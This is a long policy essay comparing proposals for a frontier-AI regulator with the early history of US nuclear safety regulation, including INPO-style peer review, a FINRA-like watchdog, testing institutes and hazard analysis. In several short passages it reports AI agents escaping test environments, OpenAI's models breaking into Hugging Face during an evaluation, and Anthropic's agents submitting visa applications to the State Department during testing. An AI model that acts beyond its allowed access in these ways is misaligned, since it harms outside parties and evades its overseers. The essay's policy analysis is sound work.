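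Electricity is a good precedent for many uses of AI. An agency that already understands medical devices is better placed to judge a diagnostic program than a new AI department would be. But the comparison leaves out the power grid, whose interstate transmission a federal commission has regulated in the United States since 1935. After a blackout in 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards. The grid needs a national regulator, even though household appliances do not, because one grid failure can affect everybody.

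A frontier model is in some ways more like the electric grid than an appliance, because thousands of products may depend on it and a fault in the model can appear in all of them. The NRC also regulates upstream, licensing reactors but not how customers use the power. An NRC analogue that covered only frontier models would be much narrower than a Department of Electricity.

Regulating AI by use also misses models that are not yet in use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before the company had sold the main model involved. No regulator of banks or hospitals would have been responsible for it. The electricity article excludes such possibilities by assumption, because it sets aside fears of malevolent superintelligence as closer to science fiction than to science. The electricity comparison is therefore a strong reason not to put one agency in charge of every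 use of AI, but it does not justify going without an agency for the most capable models.

### Resilience in place of licences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most developed case against licensing AI models in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025), they argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that nobody can reliably identify its risks before people start using it. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

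Some opponents of early AI regulation want governments to concentrate on resilience, by which they mean preparing for accidents and attacks so that they do less damage. This would include screening orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons, and helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own software to guard against cyberattacks. These defences would be useful whether or not the attacker used AI.

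Licences to build or distribute powerful AI, by contrast, belong to what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who can have the technology. They give several reasons for rejecting it:

- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and costs keep falling.
- Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law.
- If only a few companies may build models, many products will share the same weaknesses.
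- A society that relies on keeping AI scarce will have poor defences when a model leaks.

The third reason can also support having a regulator. If many products already rely on the same few models, somebody ought to inspect those models carefully, whether or not a licensing law caused the concentration.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that regulation will fix categories too early. For example, a law might label hiring "high-risk", even though AI's uses there range from rejecting candidates to turning scanned pages into text. But they call regulation versus innovation a false choice, and most of their objections are to badly drawn rules.

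The two updated their argument in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asked whether AI is normal. By their account, he thought it was not, because new models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers do not expect, and he concluded that governments might have to keep some products off the market.

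Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. A licensing law would do the first two but not the third, so by that standard it would be less extraordinary than the executive action that suspended Anthropic's models a month after their essay appeared.

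Their practical objection is that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control open models too, and then perhaps research. They ask supporters of licensing to say where those controls should end, a fair demand that Altman's 2023 proposal does not meet.

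A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and therefore consider voluntary testing before release a relatively mild intervention. They also admit that resilience, their preferred alternative to licensing, requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government does badly. They consider its record so far underwhelming and do not expect resilience to happen by default.

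Resilience works better against harms that can be reversed, such as the loss of a hospital's files in a cyberattack, than against the death of a population. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an autumn 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, makes a similar point about liability and insurance, which work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards. It concludes that catastrophic risks require licences and independent tests in advance. That follows only if licensing would prevent the catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

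The remaining disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes much of their view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first giving it the right goals. A government unsure who is right has a good reason to fund the research.

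Narayanan and Kapoor would support much of that work. Whichever view of AI proves correct, they recommend more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and mandatory reports of harmful incidents. They would prefer several regulators to one in charge of everything, so they do not advocate an AI version of the NRC. But their argument is against licences, and most of it does not count against a specialised public body.

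### An agency in search of work

Broughel extends the harm objection even to an advisory commission. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues proposed a national commission to study how to regulate AI and make recommendations. Broughel thought it would "invariably end up looking for ways to justify its own existence" and might recommend unnecessary rules. He preferred to let risks emerge and deal with them as needed.

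"Invariably" is too strong. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and it published its final report and closed in 2021, as the law required. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, then started a private organisation to continue the work, so Broughel is right that such bodies can create lasting interest in their subject. But a commission that can only write reports can do little to obstruct anyone.

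An idle agency that can refuse permission is dangerous because its officials have an incentive to ask for more evidence and extend their reach, even if they are honest and competent. If a licensing office opens before any model needs a licence, its staff will still have to describe their work to Congress every year, and they can always find more models to review. Everyone will know whom to blame if they approve a dangerous model, but the people who would have benefited from a useful one may never find out that it was blocked.

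Broughel's example of the harm regulation can do is golden rice, a crop that scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on genetically modified organisms delayed it by as much as ten years. He also cites evidence that occupational licences, such as those many states require of barbers, reduce competition and often do little for quality. That evidence is less relevant, because a bad haircut does little harm and customers can judge it for themselves, and neither is true of a reactor accident. Licensing hazardous installations is a better comparison, and its benefits can be much larger.

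Early rules can also help an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the law on small drones was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration set requirements in 2016, and that the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. The rules were probably not the only cause, since drones were also improving, but they did not stop the industry from growing.

The government can restrict AI companies even without a dedicated agency. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its models, and officials lifted the restriction after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. This may still have burdened the company less than years of licensing would.

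Broughel himself suggests a partial remedy. He would be extremely sceptical of any licensing scheme unless it made allowances for small firms and open-source developers and was easy to repeal, for instance by expiring unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date would force the agency to show what it had achieved. It would also give large companies a regular chance to get rid of an effective regulator, so it suits an experimental licensing power better than it suits the agency's research staff.

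### Harms that already occur

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Six weeks later Jan Brauner and Alan Chan replied in *Time* that people could discuss both present and future risks. Broughel cites the exchange in *Rules for Robots* when he notes that many people consider existential risk a distraction.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups through a manifesto-like text from each. One group warns that AI may exterminate humanity. Another, the accelerationists, considers regulation premature and a threat to innovation. The third group, critical scholars, cares most about surveillance, exploited workers and racial bias, and argues that the most urgent risks have already arrived. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf also prioritizes harms from present systems.

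These scholars worry that an AI equivalent of the NRC would focus on the wrong hazard. If Congress asks experts on superintelligence to design the agency, they may define a model as safe if it cannot help make a pathogen, even if it helps employers discriminate. A company could then pass every test and continue to hurt people. This is a serious objection to a regulator whose founding law mentions only catastrophes.

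Broughel reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks fraud, discrimination and weak data security are better established than existential risk, but he believes existing agencies can deal with many of these problems, whereas the critical scholars generally want new rules for them. Both sides can therefore agree that an AI version of the NRC would be a distraction, but they disagree about what it would distract from.

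Work on frontier models distracts from other AI problems only if both need the same scarce resource. That resource is probably not money or staff, since an engineer who tests models for cyberattack skills would not otherwise be investigating biased hiring. It is more likely to be Congress's time. Congress passes few major technology laws, and a fight over frontier models could easily use up the opportunity to protect personal data. Neither the *Nature* title nor the reply to it settles the question, because a public argument can cover two subjects at once more easily than a legislature can.

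Ramzanali and Lenhart would meet the objection by giving the agency existing problems to work on. They accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but consider them incomplete, because AI depends on data, cloud computing and other markets that Congress never properly regulated. They want a new expert agency that would require safety tests and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. However, these broader duties would also move the agency closer to the impossible Department of Electricity.

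A smaller agency could investigate only the present harms that reveal how models fail. If a widely used model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the agency's staff could find out whether the developer's tests should have caught the fault, and pass the case to the health regulator. Patients would benefit immediately, and the staff would learn to investigate AI, much as radiation experts learned from radium before reactors existed.

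## The case for an early body of a different kind

People who oppose licensing can still want somebody to examine AI systems now. Four designs would provide for that without a commission like the NRC:

- Peer review: AI companies send experts to inspect one another.
- An industry watchdog: companies pay for a private body that tests their models under a federal agency's supervision.
- A testing institute: government scientists study models but cannot block them.
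- Hazard analysis: safety engineers apply a method from nuclear power to AI products that people already use.

The designs differ in who does the inspecting and in what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

### Peer review among rivals

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear utilities realised that one company's bad performance could destroy public confidence in all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants separately from the NRC. In a September 2026 Los Angeles Times article, David Victor, who teaches innovation and public policy at the University of California, San Diego, urged AI companies to create a similar body. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows the organisation well but is not neutral.

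Victor thinks people confuse two jobs of regulation. One is to learn about new risks and help companies avoid them, and the other is to impose rules and punish those who break them. INPO does the first and leaves the second to the NRC. He thinks AI executives who call for regulation mostly mean the first job.

INPO has a staff of 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Roughly every two years, a team of INPO employees and experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere, and give the managers a private report and a grade. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from its members and sends the lessons to every plant.

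Privacy makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but the results still reach those who can act on them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two Cook reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

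INPO membership is voluntary, so utilities need a reason to put up with this. Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, thinks the reason is money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, reactor operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. He adds that insurance would be nearly impossible to buy for a plant outside INPO.

INPO's peer pressure also worked partly because of the NRC. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

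An AI version could spread knowledge that companies now keep to themselves, such as how an agent escaped from a test environment and which alarm failed to go off. Victor expects staffing to be harder than in nuclear power, because AI companies will not want to lend key employees or expose their secrets. He thinks enough good engineers care about keeping AI under control to staff a review body permanently, if it pays them well.

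The financial incentive would be harder to copy. AI companies do not insure one another, and an accident at one might send customers to its rivals. Congress could change this by requiring every frontier developer to pay into a common fund for large accidents, but then the scheme would no longer be purely voluntary.

Membership is the obvious weak point. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho (2026) reported in April, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. Victor would start with a few large US companies because they control most of the frontier market, but admits that the scheme is vulnerable to any company that refuses to join. Peer reviewers can also miss serious problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that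 acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel as far as its thin steel lining.

INPO is also an odd precedent for acting early, because utilities founded it only after a serious accident, 22 years after the Shippingport plant started up. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has been frightening enough to lead to a serious equivalent of INPO. He still wants companies to start now, because they may soon have to persuade more companies in more countries.

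### An industry watchdog under a federal agency

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, watches markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. FINRA is much more powerful than INPO because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

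On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would come from the industry, because good engineers and large-scale tests are expensive. The plan has several steps:

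1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model.
2. Companies voluntarily share these models for up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

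Hassabis would have the body update the tests often, perhaps every three months at first. It would consult the companies initially, but later write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The last step is a licence to release a model, although Hassabis does not call it that. His plan therefore postpones licensing until the tests have proved reliable. That is a sensible condition, but he does not say who would decide when it had been met. A test before release would also come too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use, like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

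The Trump administration was considering something similar. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator under the SEC. Companies had complained about unpredictable intervention. Anthropic's models had been suspended, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. The president had not yet reviewed the proposal, and nobody had said publicly what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

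Fortune (2026) gives a legal reason for choosing the SEC: no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Even so, the choice seems strange, since the SEC's expertise is in securities rather than software, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies. Congress would probably have to extend the SEC's authority, which was meant for finance. The courts are also wary of private regulators. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could keep a model off the market might face the same challenge.

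The most useful criticism of the plan comes from people who think it could work. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, call a body like FINRA a reasonable answer to a real problem, but they list five questions that its founders would have to settle:

- Independence: companies would pay their own examiners, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.
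- National security: the body would produce findings of military value, and its access to unreleased models would make it a target for spies.
- Legitimacy: allies may not accept standards from an American body that the industry funds, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- Access and talent: companies currently decide what outsiders may examine, and most of the people who can test frontier models work for companies.
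- Measurement: there is no settled science of testing these models, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the system.

Their first recommendation is to separate the people who define "safe" from those who build test equipment and those who carry out the tests. The first group should take no money from AI companies, although companies could pay for shared equipment. This division is good because a company gains most from influencing the standard it has to meet. It does less to address hiring, since an examiner who hopes to work for an AI laboratory next year has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays their salary now.

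### Testing institutes

Public testing institutes already exist. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States announced its own that same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

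The British and American AI institutes both employ government researchers, and neither can license a model or make a company hand one over. Companies give them access by agreement. In late 2024 the two institutes published results from joint tests they had run on Anthropic and OpenAI models before release.

Testing can reveal facts that a legislature needs to write a good rule. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. It contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Roughly 30 frontier models generally scored about 50 percent for accuracy, and the best scored about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. A rule that required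 models only to recognise such questions would therefore do little good.

A benchmark of questions and answers is less informative about agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, whose case against licensing appears above, gives the example of a flight-booking agent in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. He says a test that checks only whether the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake along the way. Examiners need the full record of what the agent did, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withhold it.

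The American institute also shows how easily a government can weaken such a body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. By August Congress was asking why the centre no longer published its safety reports. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

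Being closer to the president would not help outsiders judge whether a finding had been softened, though it could bring the centre more money and influence. Congress could give the centre a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish, except for dangerous details. Neither change would require any power over companies.

### Hazard analysis of products in use

Heidy Khlaaf has assessed safety-critical software, including software for nuclear plants. In 2023, when AI executives were comparing their technology to nuclear power, she argued that they should therefore accept the requirement that nuclear operators face, to produce detailed evidence that a system is safe for its intended use. She wanted this standard applied to AI that people already rely on, and objected to building regulation around a hypothetical superintelligence.

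A hazard analysis begins with a harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to suggest drug doses, and the harm is a patient receiving ten times the right amount. This happens only if the chatbot suggests the wrong dose, an automatic limit lets it through, and a pharmacist misses it. If the limit and the pharmacist each miss one such error in 100, and their failures are independent, then one wrong suggestion in 10,000 reaches a patient.

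The failures may not be independent. If the automatic limit uses a copy of the same model, it may accept the same errors that the chatbot makes. In the worst case it catches none of them, so one error in 100 gets past the pharmacist, and more if the pharmacist has come to trust the machine. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. Looking for it is probably more useful than calculating the final number, because the hospital learns which safeguard to replace.

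Khlaaf also borrows a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. An assessor can judge whether a car is safe on dry motorways in daylight, but not whether it is safe in general. The hospital would likewise have to state which drugs, patients and staff its chatbot is for.

Independent safety engineers could do this work with specialists from hospitals, banks or power companies, and existing regulators could review it. The method has no legal force on its own, but if a regulator refused to allow a product until the analysis was adequate, that would be licensing AI according to its use, and some current products might fail. Khlaaf's approach can therefore be stricter than Altman's, which would have exempted the models of 2023.

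The approach works least well for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything its customers will do with it. The probabilities are also unreliable when an attacker is looking for the one input that defeats every safeguard. But the approach applies to tests as well as finished products, because running a capable agent in a test environment has specific hazards. Before OpenAI's evaluation, an engineer could have asked what would happen if the agents reached the internet.

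### What existed by December 2026

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, as of 2 December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The federal government relied on voluntary arrangements instead.

An executive order in June set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, says that nobody outside can catch a mistake because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper suggests bringing in federally funded research centres that take no money from the developers. The law firm Alston & Bird points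 out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it then, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may cause trouble under antitrust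 law. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to slow down.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" that had 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter includes the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton seemed to favour such a duty after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported. His task force could recommend that role but had no statutory power to perform it.

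The binding rules came from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, and California has since added a process for validating AI auditors.

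The original FRONTIER Act nearly cut these laws short, because it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The table compares these arrangements and the four designs with the NRC's main powers.

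| Body or arrangement | Binding rules | Licences | Inspection | Penalties | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Yes | Yes | Yes, including inspectors based at plants | Yes | Yes |
| INPO | Standards that members accept | No | Yes, of members | Low grades and peer pressure | Studies members' incidents |
| Hassabis's standards body | Later | Later, for release | Models that companies submit | Exclusion from the US market, later | Develops tests |
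| UK and US testing institutes | No | No | By agreement | No | Yes |
| Khlaaf's hazard analysis | If a regulator demands it | If a regulator demands it | Review of evidence | Through a regulator | Studies failures in use |
| White House accord | No | No | Auditors who work with the companies | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | No | One report |
| State laws | Safety plans and incident reports; audits in Illinois | No | Mainly company reports and audits | Civil penalties in California and New York | Little |

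### Objections that remain

The futility objection is weak against all four designs, because their staff would study systems and incidents that already exist. The error objection is also weaker against a body that cannot block a model. It would apply fully to Hassabis's plan once the tests became compulsory, and the lack of a settled science of measurement is a good reason not to rush to make them so.

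The harm objection is strongest against the private watchdog. Large companies would fund it and help write its first tests, and they might prefer tests that are expensive for new competitors. Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, but this protects a small company only until its models are good enough to compete.

Khlaaf's proposal comes closest to answering the scholars who worry about diversion, because it starts with harm to present users. The testing institutes are more open to this criticism. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, complains that the administration treats model safety as a national security issue, which overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

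None of the designs has much effect on a company that refuses to take part, unless a government backs them. Utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC can close a plant, and brokers cannot ignore FINRA because the law makes them join. Victor suggests that AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows that the government can still intervene, but companies have less reason to join a review body if membership might not protect them from such improvised orders.

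The state laws show that governments can compel AI companies to do some things without licensing them, but these laws mostly require disclosure. Congress could also require companies to give public examiners access to their frontier models, including those used only internally, and to records of what their agents did. That would solve the testing institutes' worst problem without burdening safe projects much, provided the examiners could keep secrets.

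Access would still not let anyone stop a dangerous project. Sunstein's commission would have emergency powers to do so. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would be more likely to recognise such a risk in time if a well-funded institute had already been examining the company's models.

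## What nuclear regulators did before commercial reactors existed

The United States had experts examining reactors well before it had a nuclear industry. In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a panel of part-time advisers under Edward Teller, to judge the hazards of reactors that the AEC's laboratories and contractors wanted to build. Fermi's first reactor was then less than five years old, and the Shippingport power plant was ten years away. The committee had working reactors to study but nobody to license, because the law did not allow private reactors.

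### Trials on paper

Teller recalled that the committee was about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that friends who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. It could only advise, and the commissioners did not ask it how much risk the wider programme justified because they considered that their own decision. But its advice carried weight, because the AEC owned every reactor in the country and could decline to build one.

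Teller had ruled out trial and error because of the scale of a possible mistake. By his reckoning, an error in the manufacture of a car might kill up to ten people and one in an aeroplane 150, but an error that released a reactor's radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. The committee therefore held its trials on paper:

1. The designer imagined the worst plausible accident, which engineers soon called the maximum credible accident.
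2. The designer showed that the reactor's safety equipment would prevent this accident or contain its effects.
3. The committee tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse. If it succeeded, it judged the analysis inadequate.
4. When the members could think of nothing worse, they advised the AEC on whether the reactor was safe enough.

By 1951 the AEC required designers to submit a hazards summary report. It described the reactor, how its operators would run it and what would happen to the radioactive waste, and gave the calculations and experiments behind each safety claim. It also described the site, including its drainage, winds, earthquake risk and neighbours. AEC staff read the report first. If they found nothing unusual, the committee could reach a view without meeting. Otherwise it called in the designers. The committee held only twenty meetings between 1947 and 1953, so this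 form of regulation needed few resources.

The first engineer on the committee disagreed with its approach, telling Teller that safeguards should come from experience and that reactors were too new for anyone to have enough. He resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties. His objection was a more expert version of Ng's remark about Mars. Whether he was right depends on how much the remaining members could work out in advance.

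### What the committee could work out

*The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for a 1955 conference in Geneva, describes three ways a reactor could release its contents.

The first is a runaway chain reaction, which might begin if someone withdrew the control rods too far. Once the reaction can sustain itself without delayed neutrons, a 1 percent increase in neutrons per generation could multiply the power of a large reactor of the time a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds. The committee therefore wanted automatic shutdown devices and preferably a reactor with a negative temperature coefficient, meaning that its chain reaction weakens by itself as the reactor gets hotter.

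The second danger is the heat that the fuel goes on producing after shutdown. As a fraction of the reactor's normal power, it is roughly

0.07 × t^(−0.2)

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown. After a day, the fraction is still about 0.7 percent. In a reactor that normally produces 250 megawatts of heat, this is 1.8 megawatts, which the cooling system still has to remove. One remedy in the paper is a standby system that works by gravity and needs no pumps.

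The committee knew much less about the third danger, a chemical reaction between the hot materials of a damaged core. It could calculate how much energy molten uranium would release when it mixed with water, but not how fast, and the speed would determine how violent the accident was. The engineer who resigned was therefore right about some hazards and wrong about others.

An AEC lawyer told Congress in 1955 that the agency's excellent safety record owed much to the committee. But McCullough and colleagues wrote that people had been "exceedingly lucky" so far that no runaway reactor had killed anyone, and that accidents had been too rare to provide useful statistics. Both explanations could be partly true, but too few reactors had run for too short a time to show how much of the record was due to the committee and how much to luck.

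The AEC also checked its calculations by deliberately wrecking a reactor. At its testing station in Idaho, engineers put a small water-cooled reactor called BORAX-I through sudden power surges and found that the water turned to steam and shut the chain reaction down. In the final test, in 1954, they used a spring to eject a control rod from the core. They expected a few fuel plates to melt, but much of the core melted and an explosion blew it apart. The experiments showed that this type of reactor could survive milder accidents and that calculations could badly underestimate a severe one.

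### A reactor on a college campus

In 1949 North Carolina State College, in Raleigh, hired the physicist Clifford Beck from the government laboratory at Oak Ridge to build a teaching reactor. The AEC was eager to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. By June 1950 it had a contract with the college for the design and safety analysis of a reactor that would produce 10 kilowatts of heat, according to North Carolina State University's *History of the Nuclear Reactor Program*. A busy campus was an awkward place for a reactor, so the AEC turned to Teller's committee.

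The committee asked about runaway reactions, a large release of radioactive material after a fire, earthquake or sabotage, and leaks and accidental exposures in ordinary use. The college's answers appear in the NRC's *Part II*, the second half of a short history of the project. Beck's team chose a "water boiler", a reactor that runs on uranium dissolved in water. The chain reaction weakens sharply when the solution heats up, which people believed made the reactor "student-proof". The team added interlocks, which block unsafe sequences of actions, and surrounded the core with extremely dense concrete, partly to discourage saboteurs.

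The college needed early approval before it could commit money to the project, but it did not yet have a complete design for the AEC to approve. The AEC therefore split approval into two steps. Once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions, it could begin construction, and the AEC promised by contract to supply the fuel. The AEC then withheld the fuel until the college had answered every remaining question and the finished reactor had passed an inspection. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 5 September 1953, and the next year Congress wrote a similar two-step procedure into law for power stations.

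The AEC could enforce its conditions in Raleigh without a licensing law because it owned the fuel. This probably made both sides more relaxed about openness. More than 6,000 people visited the reactor in the first year, when the only guard was a physics student with a guest book, according to the NRC's *First Temple of the Atom*.

The reactor did not run for long. By July 1955 its fuel vessel had failed and leaked, and Beck was arranging to send parts to Oak Ridge so that experts could find out where and why, according to North Carolina State University's *Memorandum concerning disposal and examination of components from the Raleigh Research Reactor* (1955). The committee's review had listed leaks as a hazard but did not prevent this one. But the college had chosen a very small reactor, and it went on to build others. Beck, who had been one of the country's first civilian applicants, joined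 the AEC and by the end of 1956 had agreed to run the branch that evaluated reactor hazards. That made him one of the country's most important regulators, and he brought experience that nobody could have had ten years earlier.

### From distance to containment

For accidents that a designer could not rule out, the committee's first remedy was distance. In 1948 it adopted a rule of thumb for the size of the empty zone around a reactor, which Mazuzan and Walker give in words:

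R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of the zone in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The rule assumed the reactor had no protective building and half its fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) escaped in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and the time people would need to get away. Even so, someone at the edge of the zone would receive 300 roentgens of radiation, a dose that can kill.

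| Reactor | Heat output | Radius of empty zone | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State | 10 kilowatts | 0.03 miles, or about 170 feet | 2 acres |
| Small test reactor | 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| Large power station | 3,000 megawatts | 17 miles | 940 square miles |

A tiny reactor on a campus could easily meet the rule, but a large power station of about 1,000 megawatts of electricity would have needed an empty area nearly as large as Rhode Island. Because the required area was proportional to the reactor's power, a utility could not have saved land by building several small reactors on separate sites. The committee also wanted a second area, outside the empty zone, without any large town or important industry, but it could not find a formula for it because too much depended on local weather, water and geology.

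Utilities wanted to build near their customers because long transmission lines were expensive, and engineers made this possible by enclosing reactors in containment buildings. At West Milton in New York, within 30 miles of Albany, General Electric put a reactor for the submarine programme inside a large steel shell. A gas-tight concrete building soon followed at a laboratory near Chicago, and Shippingport had containment too. The committee supported the change. General Electric came up with the first such building, but a conservative distance rule had probably given designers a good reason to look for a better solution than distance.

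Containment improved safety. At Three Mile Island the building kept in most of the radioactive material, and Chernobyl had no comparable structure. But regulators now had to rely on judgment instead of a simple formula, because nobody had worked out how many miles of distance a steel shell could replace. In 1958 the AEC considered a small power reactor beside the town of Elk River in Minnesota. The applicant calculated that after the maximum credible accident, enough radioactive iodine would leak from the building to give someone at the boundary 4,800 rems (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid in eight hours. The committee and the staff thought this was too high, but they recommended the site anyway, provided that the building met its leakage limit and the owner acquired more land. A few months later Beck said he would worry about anything above 200 rems.

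During the same discussions, a committee member pointed out that the committee had always assumed the maximum credible accident would happen and had never analysed how likely it was. This was a serious gap in the method, because a designer who calls an accident incredible does not have to guard against it. A reactor's safety therefore depends heavily on who decides which accidents are credible.

### Rules for an industry that was about to exist

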